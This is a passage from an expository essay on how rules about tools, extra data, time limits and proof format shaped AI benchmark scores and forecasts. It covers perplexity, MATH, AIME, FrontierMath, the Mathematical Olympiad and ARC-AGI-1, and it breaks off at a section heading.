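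*Retro-li* (2024) offers some evidence on the other side. It tested a small version of RETRO on kinds of text that differed from the model's training data, and retrieval helped most where the change of subject was largest. Without the retrieved passages, performance dropped to about that of a model built without retrieval, so the benefit came from the passages and not from the extra weights that RETRO adds. Lookup is therefore useful on unfamiliar text, but the result also confirms that the improvement belongs to the model and its store together.

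The WikiText-103 records are now mainly of historical interest. By 2019, a larger model called Megatron had already reached a perplexity of 10.81 without any lookup, after training on much more text. Developers of leading models have long since moved on to exams, programming tasks and tests of agents.

### Forecasts of perplexity

Perplexity also caused trouble for people who tried to predict progress. The question *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?* drew a combined prediction of 39.6 from 33 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts once the answers are known. Under the question's written resolution criteria, the answer was 50.1, which made the forecasters look far too optimistic about language models in the year that OpenAI released GPT-2.

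A later commenter on Metaculus' record blamed the miss mostly on how the question's wording turned "progress" into a particular number. The published scores support this. *The Importance of the Current Input in Sequence Modeling* (2021) lists a model from *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) with exactly the resolved score when its weights stay fixed and 44.8 with dynamic evaluation. OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on penn treebank word* lists lower scores from the same year for models that had also trained on large amounts of other text: 35.76 for GPT-2 and 31.3 for a model built on Google's BERT.

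| What counts as a valid result | Best of these 2019 scores | Error in the 39.6 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Training on other text allowed | 31.3 | 8.3 points too cautious |
| Penn Treebank text only, with dynamic evaluation | 44.8 | 5.2 points too optimistic |
| Penn Treebank text only, with fixed weights | 50.1 | 10.5 points too optimistic |

The match with the last row suggests that whoever resolved the question excluded both outside training text and adaptation during the test. That choice is defensible if the goal is to isolate improvements in network design. But it left out the main development of 2019, training on far more text, so a forecaster who predicted that development would have lost points for it.

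In September 2021 the forecaster Matthew Barnett tried again with a longer horizon, asking for the best Penn Treebank perplexity by the end of 2024 (Barnett 2021, *What will be the best perplexity score by a language model*). The combined forecast was 19.9, just below the 20.5 that GPT-3 had already scored in 2020. Whether GPT-3 was a jump in progress is still in dispute. Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025, so there is no answer to compare with the forecast.

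Forecasters did better on a question about WikiText-103. Metaculus (2021) asked for the lowest perplexity that any model "not trained on extra data" would reach by 14 February 2023. Forecasters predicted 15.5 and the result was 14.8, so they slightly underestimated progress. The result matches the score in *GNN-LM* (2021), whose system started from a model with a perplexity of 18.7. Adding a component that links the current text to similar training passages lowered the perplexity to 16.8, and adding kNN lookup lowered it to 14.8.

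If that was the winning entry, the rule against extra data allowed a system whose whole improvement came from stored training text, because a store built from the standard training set adds no data. For an earlier date, a question in a related Metaculus series on the same benchmark resolved at 15.8, which matches the score of kNN-LM with its cache of recent test words. The Penn Treebank question had apparently ruled out a model that learned from the test text during evaluation, but the WikiText-103 series appears to have accepted one.

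## Mathematics tests taken with a calculator or code

Rules about outside help also mattered for mathematics tests, where people argued over calculators and code. In 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school contests. The researchers wanted to measure problem solving, meaning the ability to analyse a problem, pick promising approaches from many possible ones and combine them into an answer. Language models could already do "plug-and-chug" calculation, which only requires putting numbers into a known formula, so the researchers looked for problems that demanded more. The best model they tried got 6.9 percent right.

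For comparison, six university students tried 20 of the problems in an hour, calculating by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved eight. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two only because of arithmetic mistakes. With an ordinary calculator, the medallist would probably have got a perfect score, which would have been a better measure of problem solving. In Lovett's terms, arithmetic is mostly an access skill on this test. Code is a bigger concern than a calculator because a program can do the problem solving as well.

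The risk is greatest on contests like the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which supplied some of MATH's hardest problems. Students who did well in an earlier contest have three hours to solve 15 problems without calculators, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In MATH, 1,324 of the 5,000 test questions are in the top difficulty level, which includes the AIME problems, according to *MATH Level 5*, a page by the research group Epoch AI. AI developers also use each year's AIME as a separate test, and its two versions provide 30 new problems a year.

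### One problem, solved by hand and by program

The last problem on one of the 2025 papers concerns three positive whole numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, none of them larger than 3⁶, which is 729. How many ordered triples make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷, which is 2,187? (The contest asks only for the last three digits of the count.)

A student working by hand has to find some structure in the cubes:

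1. The cube of a multiple of 3 is a multiple of 9, and every other cube is one more or one less than a multiple of 9. For the sum to be a multiple of 9, either all three numbers are multiples of 3, or exactly one is and the other two cubes cancel out.
2. Suppose exactly one is a multiple of 3. It can be *a*, *b* or *c*, and it has 243 possible values. One of the other two numbers has 486 possible values. The last number is then fixed, because the 486 numbers up to 729 that are not multiples of 3 have cubes with 486 different remainders on division by 2,187, and exactly one of those remainders completes the sum. That gives 3 × 243 × 486 = 354,294 triples.
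3. Suppose all three are multiples of 3. Dividing each by 3 leaves a smaller version of the same problem, with numbers up to 243 and a sum of cubes that must be a multiple of 81. The same reasoning gives another 354,294 triples in which exactly one of the smaller numbers is a multiple of 3, and 177,147 in which all of them are.

The total is 885,735, so the answer is 735. Most of the difficulty is in the second step, where the student has to see that two of the numbers determine the third.

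A programmer can skip all of this:

```
count = 0
for a in range(1, 730):
    for b in range(1, 730):
        for c in range(1, 730):
            if (a**3 + b**3 + c**3) % 2187 == 0:
                count += 1
print(count)
```

The program tries all 387,420,489 triples and counts the ones that work, which takes an ordinary computer a few minutes. A slightly better program finishes in under a second by storing the remainders of the 729 cubes in a table and looking up the third number instead of trying every possibility. Whoever writes either program has to understand the question but doesn't need to know anything about the remainders of cubes.

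### Scores with and without Python

Models in mid-2025 almost never solved this problem without code. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* lists it as one of four problems, out of 105 from three contests, that no model had solved in results from Epoch or MathArena, another independent tester. Epoch then gave the problem to xAI's Grok 4 100 more times, and Grok 4 got it right twice.

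Models with Python were already solving the triples problem. OpenAI (2025) reported in April 2025 that its small model o4-mini, when it could run Python, scored 99.5 percent on the 2025 AIME with one attempt per problem. That is an average of 0.15 mistakes on 30 problems. Even if every mistake was on the triples problem, o4-mini must have solved it at least 85 percent of the time.

Without tools, o4-mini scored 92.7 percent on the AIME, AINews reported, which is about 2.2 mistakes in 30 problems. With Python it scored 99.5 percent, so the tool removed more than nine-tenths of its errors. This comparison is an ablation, since only the tool changes. Comparing the 99.5 percent with another company's score without tools would mix the effect of Python with any difference between the models. OpenAI acknowledged that a computer makes the AIME meaningfully easier and warned that its results with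 Python "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access". It presented them as an example of how well the model uses its tools.

Even for that purpose, the AIME is a weak test because the scores are so close to the maximum. OpenAI's larger model, o3, scored 98.4 percent with Python. The two models differ by a third of one problem, which is weak evidence that either is better at using code.

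xAI published charts that July with higher AIME scores for Grok 4 when it had Python, along with scores on the HMMT, a contest run by students at Harvard and MIT. Epoch objected that the Python results should not have been there at all. People solve these problems by hand, it argued, and the authors never intended them to stay hard for someone who can write code. xAI had paid for Epoch's evaluation, though Epoch kept control of what it wrote, so it had little reason to be harsh. It called some of the charts misleading but said that this did not change its overall conclusion that Grok 4 had reached the frontier in mathematics.

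OpenAI would keep and label math scores obtained with a calculator or code, while Epoch would disregard them. Epoch's advice seems right for anyone who wants to know how well a model reasons mathematically. The labelled score is still useful to someone who plans to use the model with Python, although contest problems don't represent that person's work well.

Even without Python, a model may not use the insight the problem's author had in mind. Another 2025 AIME problem rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60 degrees around the origin and asks where the new curve crosses the old one in the lower right quarter of the plane. A student can notice that rotating this parabola has the same effect as reflecting it in a certain line. The crossing point must lie on that line, so the student only has to solve a quadratic equation. Epoch found that the models instead wrote out the equation of the rotated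 curve, substituted one equation into the other and solved the resulting fourth-degree equation. On a hard HMMT problem about a hexagon, Grok 4 used a quadruple integral, while the official solution uses a short geometric argument.

A student with an average of 12 minutes per problem rarely has time to work like this. The AIME rewards insight in people partly because they calculate slowly and make mistakes. A model that can write out pages of algebra quickly and accurately doesn't have that limit, even without Python. A no-tools rule therefore makes models' scores more comparable with one another, but a model and a student who both solve 28 of 30 problems may still have different abilities. Not every model relies so heavily on calculation. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* found that Google's model used coordinates much less than earlier models did and took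 a more conceptual approach to geometry.

### FrontierMath and code from the start

Epoch designed its benchmark, FrontierMath, to stay hard even when models can use code. It began with 350 problems, ranging from advanced undergraduate work to early-career research, with 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 especially hard ones in Tier 4. Each problem has a short answer, usually a whole number or an exact expression. Epoch published only 12 problems as samples.

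Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the model Python, a set of mathematical libraries and up to 30 seconds for each run. The first program for the triples problem would exceed that limit, but the second, which uses a table, would finish easily. FrontierMath therefore needs problems that remain hard for someone who can write the second program.

A solver can get around a hard problem by computing the answer for small cases and guessing the pattern. Epoch saw Deep Think do this on a variant of a public sample problem about a procedure that partly sorts a list. The intended solution uses a formula from a 2020 paper, which the solver can look up or derive. When Deep Think tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating results for short lists and extrapolating. Epoch says it designs the real problems to resist this, and that the sample is more straightforward than problems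 in even the lower tiers are meant to be.

In the first section's example, a calculator could answer 60 of the 100 arithmetic questions and was no help with the other 40. FrontierMath is an attempt to build a test entirely from questions like those 40. Every model also gets Python, so a developer cannot produce a sudden rise in scores by adding it to a system that lacked it.

Web search can provide a shortcut, as code can. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that Epoch also considers search valid on FrontierMath, because the problems are private and mathematicians look things up. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. The model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding the preprint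 deserves credit, as it would for a human researcher, but a problem solved this way tests searching and reading more than invention. Epoch's earlier evaluation of Deep Think noted that the more prior work someone knows, the less they need to invent.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has most of the problems and solutions, which raises the possibility of a leak. Epoch holds some back to check for this. On the Tier 1 to 3 problems, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52 percent on those whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 percent on the rest. On Tier 4, however, it scored 55 percent on the problems Epoch had held back and 25 percent on the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that OpenAI's access raised the model's score.

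Scores on FrontierMath have risen quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a forecasting survey that opened when the best score was 2 percent. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

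Access to Python cannot explain this rise, because models had it throughout. A change in the questions may explain part of it. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version with corrections to 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, about two-fifths of the total, and to 12 in Tier 4. A model that solves a problem correctly still loses points if the answer key is wrong. If all 123 corrections had fixed wrong answers, even a perfect solver could have scored only about 59 percent on the original Tiers 1 to 3. Some corrections presumably changed only the wording, so the real limit was probably higher. Even so, GPT-5.4 Pro's score of about 50 percent on the old version may have understated its ability, and scores from before and after June 2026 aren't comparable without an adjustment.

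### Forecasts of MATH scores

Forecasters also had to decide whether to count calculators and code on MATH. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of the dataset's makers, commissioned predictions from the forecasting platform Hypermind. The forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7 percent for June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual figure was 50.3 percent. That score came from Minerva, a language model trained on extra mathematical text, which Google announced on the last day that counted.

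The tool rule made no difference here because Minerva used neither a calculator nor code, but the number of attempts mattered. Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer, a simple form of candidate search. With one solution per problem, it scored 33.6 percent by Google's figures. Allowing only one attempt would have almost halved the forecasters' error, but their forecasts would still have been far too low.

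Steinhardt then made his own forecast for June 2023. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), he estimated that calculation errors caused about 30 percent of Minerva's remaining mistakes, worth roughly 15 percentage points. He listed a calculator among the possible sources of improvement and estimated a 50 percent or so chance that someone would try one if at least one company published a paper focused on mathematics, so he evidently expected a result obtained with a calculator to count.

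A score of 69.6 percent settled the forecast. It was slightly below Steinhardt's median and came from a version of GPT-4 that worked without tools. Steinhardt excluded a score about ten points higher in the same paper because that system had trained on data the rules did not allow. Less than two months after the deadline, other researchers reported 84.3 percent for GPT-4 with a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run Python. If they had published before July, the answer would have depended on a rule about tools that the question's text did not contain. One of MATH's creators said that using calculators or scripts should disqualify a result, but a reader replied that nothing in the text of the public version of the forecast, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), ruled them out.

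In April 2022, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who wrote the perplexity question that Metaculus annulled, offered to bet against people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by January 2026, at even odds, or by January 2030, at three to one in their favour. The milestones included a robot that could wash dishes and put them away, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad and a score above 90 percent on MATH. For the MATH score, they ruled out calculators and "script executors" in advance, citing Hendrycks's explanation that with a script executor "cleverness is rarely needed".

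Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, because they expected to lose. No system had yet passed 90 percent on MATH, even with code, so the no-calculator rule didn't decide the bet. They would probably have lost the 2026 version, since models passed 90 percent on MATH without tools in 2024 and AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in July 2025.

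Barnett explained that he had misjudged the test. He had relied on descriptions of MATH as a set of hard competition problems, and when he later downloaded it, he estimated that about 80 percent of the problems were plug-and-chug. He also noticed that the record of 6.9 percent came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model, so the low score had made the problems look harder than they were. If his estimate is right, banning code kept programs from replacing insight on only a minority of the problems, and on the rest it mainly let arithmetic mistakes lower the score.

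Some commenters on the offer also questioned why anyone should care what a model can do without a calculator, since an AI system in the real world would have one. That is a fair objection to the rule in a bet about how soon AI will become dangerous, because the danger depends on what the whole system can do. The rule makes more sense if the MATH score is meant as evidence about the model's reasoning, which might carry over to problems that no short program can solve.

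Metaculus used the same restriction for an older question. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked for the best result by 2025, and a clarification in early 2022 excluded calculators and scripts. The answer was 94.8 percent, and the forecasters' combined prediction was 95 percent. The close match is weak evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until 1 January 2025 and OpenAI had published the same score for its o1 model the previous September. The Metaculus median from July 2022 is a better test. Steinhardt recorded it as 88 percent for June 2025, and models passed that figure ahead of the date.

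o1 reached 94.8 percent without tools, so allowing code could have raised the answer by at most 5.2 points. In the summer of 2023, when the best scores with and without code were 84.3 and 69.6 percent, the same rule was worth almost 15.

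## The Mathematical Olympiad and two kinds of proof-finding system

The program that counted triples for the AIME problem would be of little use at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where students have to prove their answers. The contest dates from 1959, and each country sends a team of six school students. Contestants solve three problems with pen and paper on each of two days, with 4.5 hours per day. Graders give each solution up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* explains that a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point. About 8 percent of contestants win gold. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the last ten contests before 2025, and the others required five.

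Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who blogs as vEnhance, describes the grading. Before the exam, the organizers write a marking scheme for each problem. Afterward, graders called coordinators read the solutions and settle each score with the student's team leader, who argues for as many points as possible.

The Mathematical Olympiad is meant to test the ability to find a rigorous proof of something unfamiliar. Some AI systems have reached medal scores by searching for proofs that a computer can check, and others by writing proofs in ordinary language for people to read.

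### AlphaProof's search for proofs

A computer can check a proof only if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, which has exact rules for every step. In Lean, the statement to prove is called a goal, and the user applies tactics, which are standard steps that replace a goal with simpler ones. Suppose the goal is to prove that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². The induction tactic replaces this with two goals: the claim is true for *n* = 0, and if it is true for *n*, it is also true for *n* + 1. The second reduces to *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)², which an algebra tactic can prove. Lean then checks the proof and rejects it if any step is missing.

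Google's AlphaProof automates this process. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it works:

1. Before the contest, a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Variations on these brought the practice set to 80 million, according to slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai.
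2. To attack a problem, a trained network looks at the current goal and proposes tactics. The system tries them and extends the most promising partial proofs, much as a chess program explores moves. This is candidate search, with Lean deciding which candidates are correct. A complete proof earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.
3. The network trains on every proof that passes, so it proposes better tactics for the next problem.
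4. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variants of the contest problems and trained on the ones it could prove, until it found a full solution to the original. Boulay and colleagues put the number of variants for a hard problem in the hundreds of thousands.

A Lean user's summary of a DeepMind interview, in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), gives examples of such variants, such as proving a statement only for even numbers, or only for rational ones. The first problem of 2024 shows why this can help. It asks for every real number α such that

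⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋

is a multiple of *n* for every positive whole number *n*, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If α has to be a whole number, the rounding disappears and the sum is α*n*(*n* + 1)/2. That is a multiple of *n* for every *n* only when α is even. The even numbers turn out to be the answer to the full problem too, so a system that has solved the variant knows what to prove and only has to rule out the fractions and irrational numbers.

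A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. Its language model suggests points to add to the diagram, and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them. On the 2024 geometry problem, it added a point that created many pairs of similar triangles and finished the proof 19 seconds after receiving the translated problem.

Together the two systems scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold. They earned full marks on four problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved, and no points on the two combinatorics problems. People had translated the problems into formal language. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

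### Proofs in ordinary language

A year later, Google DeepMind entered a language model instead. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it read the official problems, wrote its proofs in English within the 4.5-hour limit and scored 35. The model explored several possible solutions in parallel before answering. Google had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on how to approach the IMO.

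OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model of its own. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes its researchers as saying that the model worked under the contest's time limits without tools or internet access, and that they had done very little work specific to the IMO. Both models solved the first five problems and scored nothing on the sixth. Only six of the 630 human contestants solved that one completely, according to *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*

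| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | 4.5 hours per session | 4.5 hours per session |
| Form of the problems | Formal, translated by people | Official wording | Official wording |
| Check on a proof before submission | Formal software | The model's own judgement | The model's own judgement |
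| Graders | Two mathematicians with IMO gold medals | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists |

The formal route also reached gold level in 2025. *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, from the start-up Harmonic, reported that its system, Aristotle, had produced machine-checked proofs for the same five problems. Aristotle is partly a hybrid, because it combines a search for formal proofs with informal reasoning, as *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes.

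In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports 42 points for dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family. Huawei's entry, an agent built for competitions, also scored 42. According to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), it turned each problem into a formal representation and could use outside tools for algebra and drawing diagrams. The 2025 language models had no such tools, so Huawei's seven-point lead over them partly reflects different test conditions, as does the gap between AIME scores with and without Python.

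### Comparing 28 points with 35

Google DeepMind's IMO score rose by seven points, the value of one problem, between 2024 and 2025. The gain looks very different if some conditions stay fixed.

If only work done within the contest's time limit counts, the 2024 systems certainly keep the 7 points for geometry. They keep no others if the remaining three solutions each took longer than 4.5 hours, which seems likely because Luong and Lockhart describe two to three days of computation. The gain would then be 28 points instead of 7. It would be even larger if the systems had to read the official wording, because they could not have started without the hand translation.

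Another possible measure is the hardest problem solved. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, which range from 5 to 50 for the 2025 problems. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. In 2025, language models solved the five problems rated 25 or below but not the sixth, rated 50. By this measure the record fell from 40 to 25, but only because the 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50. Epoch concluded that the results could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof. The language models nevertheless scored 35 points, compared with AlphaProof's 28.

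The systems also differed in how their proofs were checked, which affected how they found proofs as well as how people graded them. AlphaProof could try a huge number of steps and use Lean to check which ones worked, so it needed good guesses but did not need to recognize a valid proof. A language model that writes in English has no such checker and has to catch its own mistakes. Epoch thought this reliability was the real achievement of 2025, because the models produced five proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission per problem.

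The change also affects which other subjects the systems might handle. AlphaProof can only work on statements that someone has translated into Lean, whereas a model that can judge an argument in English might apply the same skill to subjects that have no formal checker. OpenAI's researchers gave this as the main reason for their excitement. The IMO score alone can't confirm that the skill transfers, since every problem in the contest is mathematical.

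### Tao's objection

The mathematician Terence Tao argued that even results from the same year were hard to compare. In comments that *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reproduces, he imagined an IMO team leader who might give the students several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, allow proof software, let all six students work together, suggest good approaches, or submit only the best of six solutions. If the team does badly, the leader might withdraw it without telling anyone. The students still write every solution, but a team that would struggle to win bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold.

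Choosing the best of six solutions can raise the score without any student getting better at mathematics. Suppose each student has a 30 percent chance of solving any problem and gets no partial credit. One student then averages 12.6 points. If the six work independently, the chance that at least one solves a given problem is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent. If the leader can recognize a correct proof, the submitted solutions would average 37 points, enough for gold in 2025.

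Several of Tao's changes resemble what the companies did. Google DeepMind's 2024 systems had extra days, rewritten problems and proof software. Its 2025 model had general hints and explored solutions in parallel, which is somewhat like working as a team. A 4.5-hour limit does little to restrain such a system, because a company can fit more work into that time by using more computers.

Tests of an ordinary public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, support Tao's point. When the independent tester MathArena ran it on the 2025 problems, it fell short of bronze, even though it wrote 32 solutions for each answer and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament. Other researchers then got it to solve the first five problems by adding software around it and giving it hints, such as to use induction on the first problem.

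The companies could reply that the graders had held everyone to the same standard of proof. Luong and Lockhart wrote that IMO coordinators had graded Google's solutions by the criteria they used for students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. Some people involved in the contest disputed how official the grading was. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to grade solutions on the spot, without the confidential marking schemes and group discussion used for students' scripts. *IMO 2025* (2025) calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best".

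The scores are probably right. Both companies published their solutions, outside readers found valid proofs in the ones they checked, and graders have little room to disagree about a complete proof. But Tao's objection was about how the systems arrived at their proofs, which grading does not assess. Google's announcement included the IMO's caution that its review did not cover the system, the process or the underlying model.

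*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* offers a better reply: nearly all teenagers would still score zero with most of the advantages Tao describes. The results therefore show that AI can solve hard Olympiad problems, whatever the exact conditions. They are much less useful for measuring how fast that ability is improving, or for ranking two companies whose scores are close.

### The Grand Challenge and the bet

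Forecasters had tried to settle the conditions years earlier. The *IMO Grand Challenge*, a proposal from a committee of researchers, asked for an AI that could win gold under these rules:

- The AI receives each problem in Lean and has to return a proof in Lean, which the software must be able to check within 10 minutes.
- It has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power and no internet access.
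- It gets no partial credit.
- Its developers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest.

The committee chose formal proofs "to remove ambiguity about the scoring rules", but that choice also specified the mechanism a system had to use. No gold-level result in 2025 met all the rules. The models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind worked in English and were proprietary. Harmonic published its formal proofs after the contest, but the rules required the system itself to be published beforehand. On the Lean community's forum, Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, wrote that the assumption that a system would be formal had "turned out to be weak". The IMO seems to have made the same assumption that year, since an OpenAI researcher said the IMO had invited the company to a Lean version of the contest but never offered one in ordinary language.

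Formal rules don't remove every ambiguity either. *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025) gives Lean versions of the 2025 problems and says that using different translations would deserve criticism as a way of avoiding comparison. All five non-geometry problems that year asked contestants to determine something. If the translator writes the answer into the Lean statement, the AI only has to prove it, which is easier than what the contestants have to do.

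The best-known bet on the question was between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how smoothly AI would progress. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from February 2022, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would be good enough to win gold at a contest between 2022 and 2025, "under time controls etc. of grand challenge". Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent, but he objected to the challenge's open-source rule and said his figure was for "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

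Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of credit if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

The word "etc." left the mechanism unclear. Christiano later explained, in a comment quoted on the page for the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had used the Grand Challenge definition, which, read strictly, would have ruled out proofs in English. He still confirmed Yudkowsky's win after the 2025 results. His decision seems right, because the formal rule was meant to make grading unambiguous and nobody seriously disputed that the proofs were correct. Reading the official problems is also harder for an AI than receiving a translation. A separate market,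 *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, avoided the ambiguity over proof format by accepting formal or informal proofs and fixing only the time limit.

The win is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement, because he had still thought gold unlikely and the problems were unusually easy. Five of the six were rated 25 or below for difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000. Christiano had warned that a gold medal was a noisy measure for machines, because an AI with four chances might get one easy set of problems.

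Christiano had more confidence in a second forecast, a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. To avoid arguments, he specified in advance that the hardest problem would be number 6, or number 3 if number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics. Under this rule, the 2024 problem was number 3. AlphaProof failed to solve it, though it did solve number 6, which Google DeepMind called the hardest. The 2025 problem was number 6, and both language models failed to solve it. Christiano's forecast therefore held, but only just, since perfect scores followed in July 2026.

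## ARC-AGI-1 and searching through thousands of programs

AlphaProof could try huge numbers of proof steps because Lean rejected the ones that didn't work. ARC-AGI-1, François Chollet's puzzle test, offers a similar check because every puzzle comes with a few solved examples. Between 2020 and 2024, the best scores rose from about 20 percent to 87.5 percent, and people achieved them with four quite different methods.

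### The puzzles

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and then one new "before" grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing "after" grid. Here is a very simple puzzle of this kind, with R for a red cell, B for a blue one and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1
before:  R . . . B       after:  . . . R B

Example 2
before:  . R .           after:  . . .
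         . . .                   . . .
         . . .                   . R .
         . B .                   . B .

New grid
before:  B . . . R .     after:  ?
```

The red cell moves toward the blue one until they touch, so the answer is B R followed by four dots. Real puzzles have 3.3 examples on average, ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. In one, a diagonal line bounces off obstacles, and another requires the solver to pick out the shape that appears most often. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Test-takers originally had three attempts and later had two.

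Chollet made 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If one person learns to play a new game well in ten hours and another needs a thousand to reach the same level, the first learned far more efficiently, but a test of how well they play at the end would not show it.

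Developers can also "buy" skill, as Chollet put it, in two ways. One is to build in knowledge by hand. When an engineer works out how to solve a type of problem and writes the solution as a program, the intelligence is the engineer's, not the program's. The other is to supply unlimited data. Chollet imagined a table that pairs recorded situations in a video game with good moves, plus a rule for finding the recorded situation closest to the current one. This is a more practical version of Block's lookup machine. Given enough recordings from almost any video game, the table could win that game, but it would be useless in another.

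ARC-AGI-1 was meant to make it difficult to score well through either knowledge that developers build into a system or large amounts of training data. Every puzzle has its own rule, neither developers nor their systems know the private puzzles in advance, and solving the puzzles requires only the sort of knowledge that young children have about objects, small numbers and shapes.

Chollet suggested that a solver might search for a solution by generating many candidate programs, keeping those that turned the example inputs into the right outputs, and running the best three on the new grid. He expected this to require a programming language that could express anything a puzzle might ask for, and he thought creating one would be important progress. He also admitted that the test might have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts" and planned public contests to expose them.

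### Hand-written operations

The first contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and drew 914 teams. The winner, who used the name Icecuber, wrote a fixed set of grid operations by hand and had a computer combine them. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes how the program applies operations to the example grids and to pieces of them, then keeps applying operations to the results until some combination produces the right output. The program then runs that combination on the new grid.

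The second-place system worked similarly, with 50 operations, according to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Fifty operations make 2,500 sequences of two steps, 125,000 of three and 312.5 million of five, so a computer can try every short sequence but soon runs out of time on longer ones. The search solves the red-and-blue puzzle in one step if the programmer has included an operation that slides one object until it touches another, but otherwise it may never find the answer.

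*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Icecuber's program solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles within the contest's limits on computing. The puzzles were new to everyone who entered, so no answers had leaked. But the score depended heavily on how well one programmer had guessed which operations the puzzles would require, and Chollet had wanted to exclude such hand-built knowledge. Icecuber wrote that the solution didn't seem to bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) any closer.

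Chollet judged the test itself more harshly. He wrote in 2024 that basic enumeration could already reach up to 50 percent years earlier, when language models scored close to zero. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder successor, says that puzzles open to brute force "provide no signal with regard to AGI progress". If half the puzzles are open to brute force, a system could have climbed from 0 to 50 percent without showing any of the ability Chollet wanted to measure.

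### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

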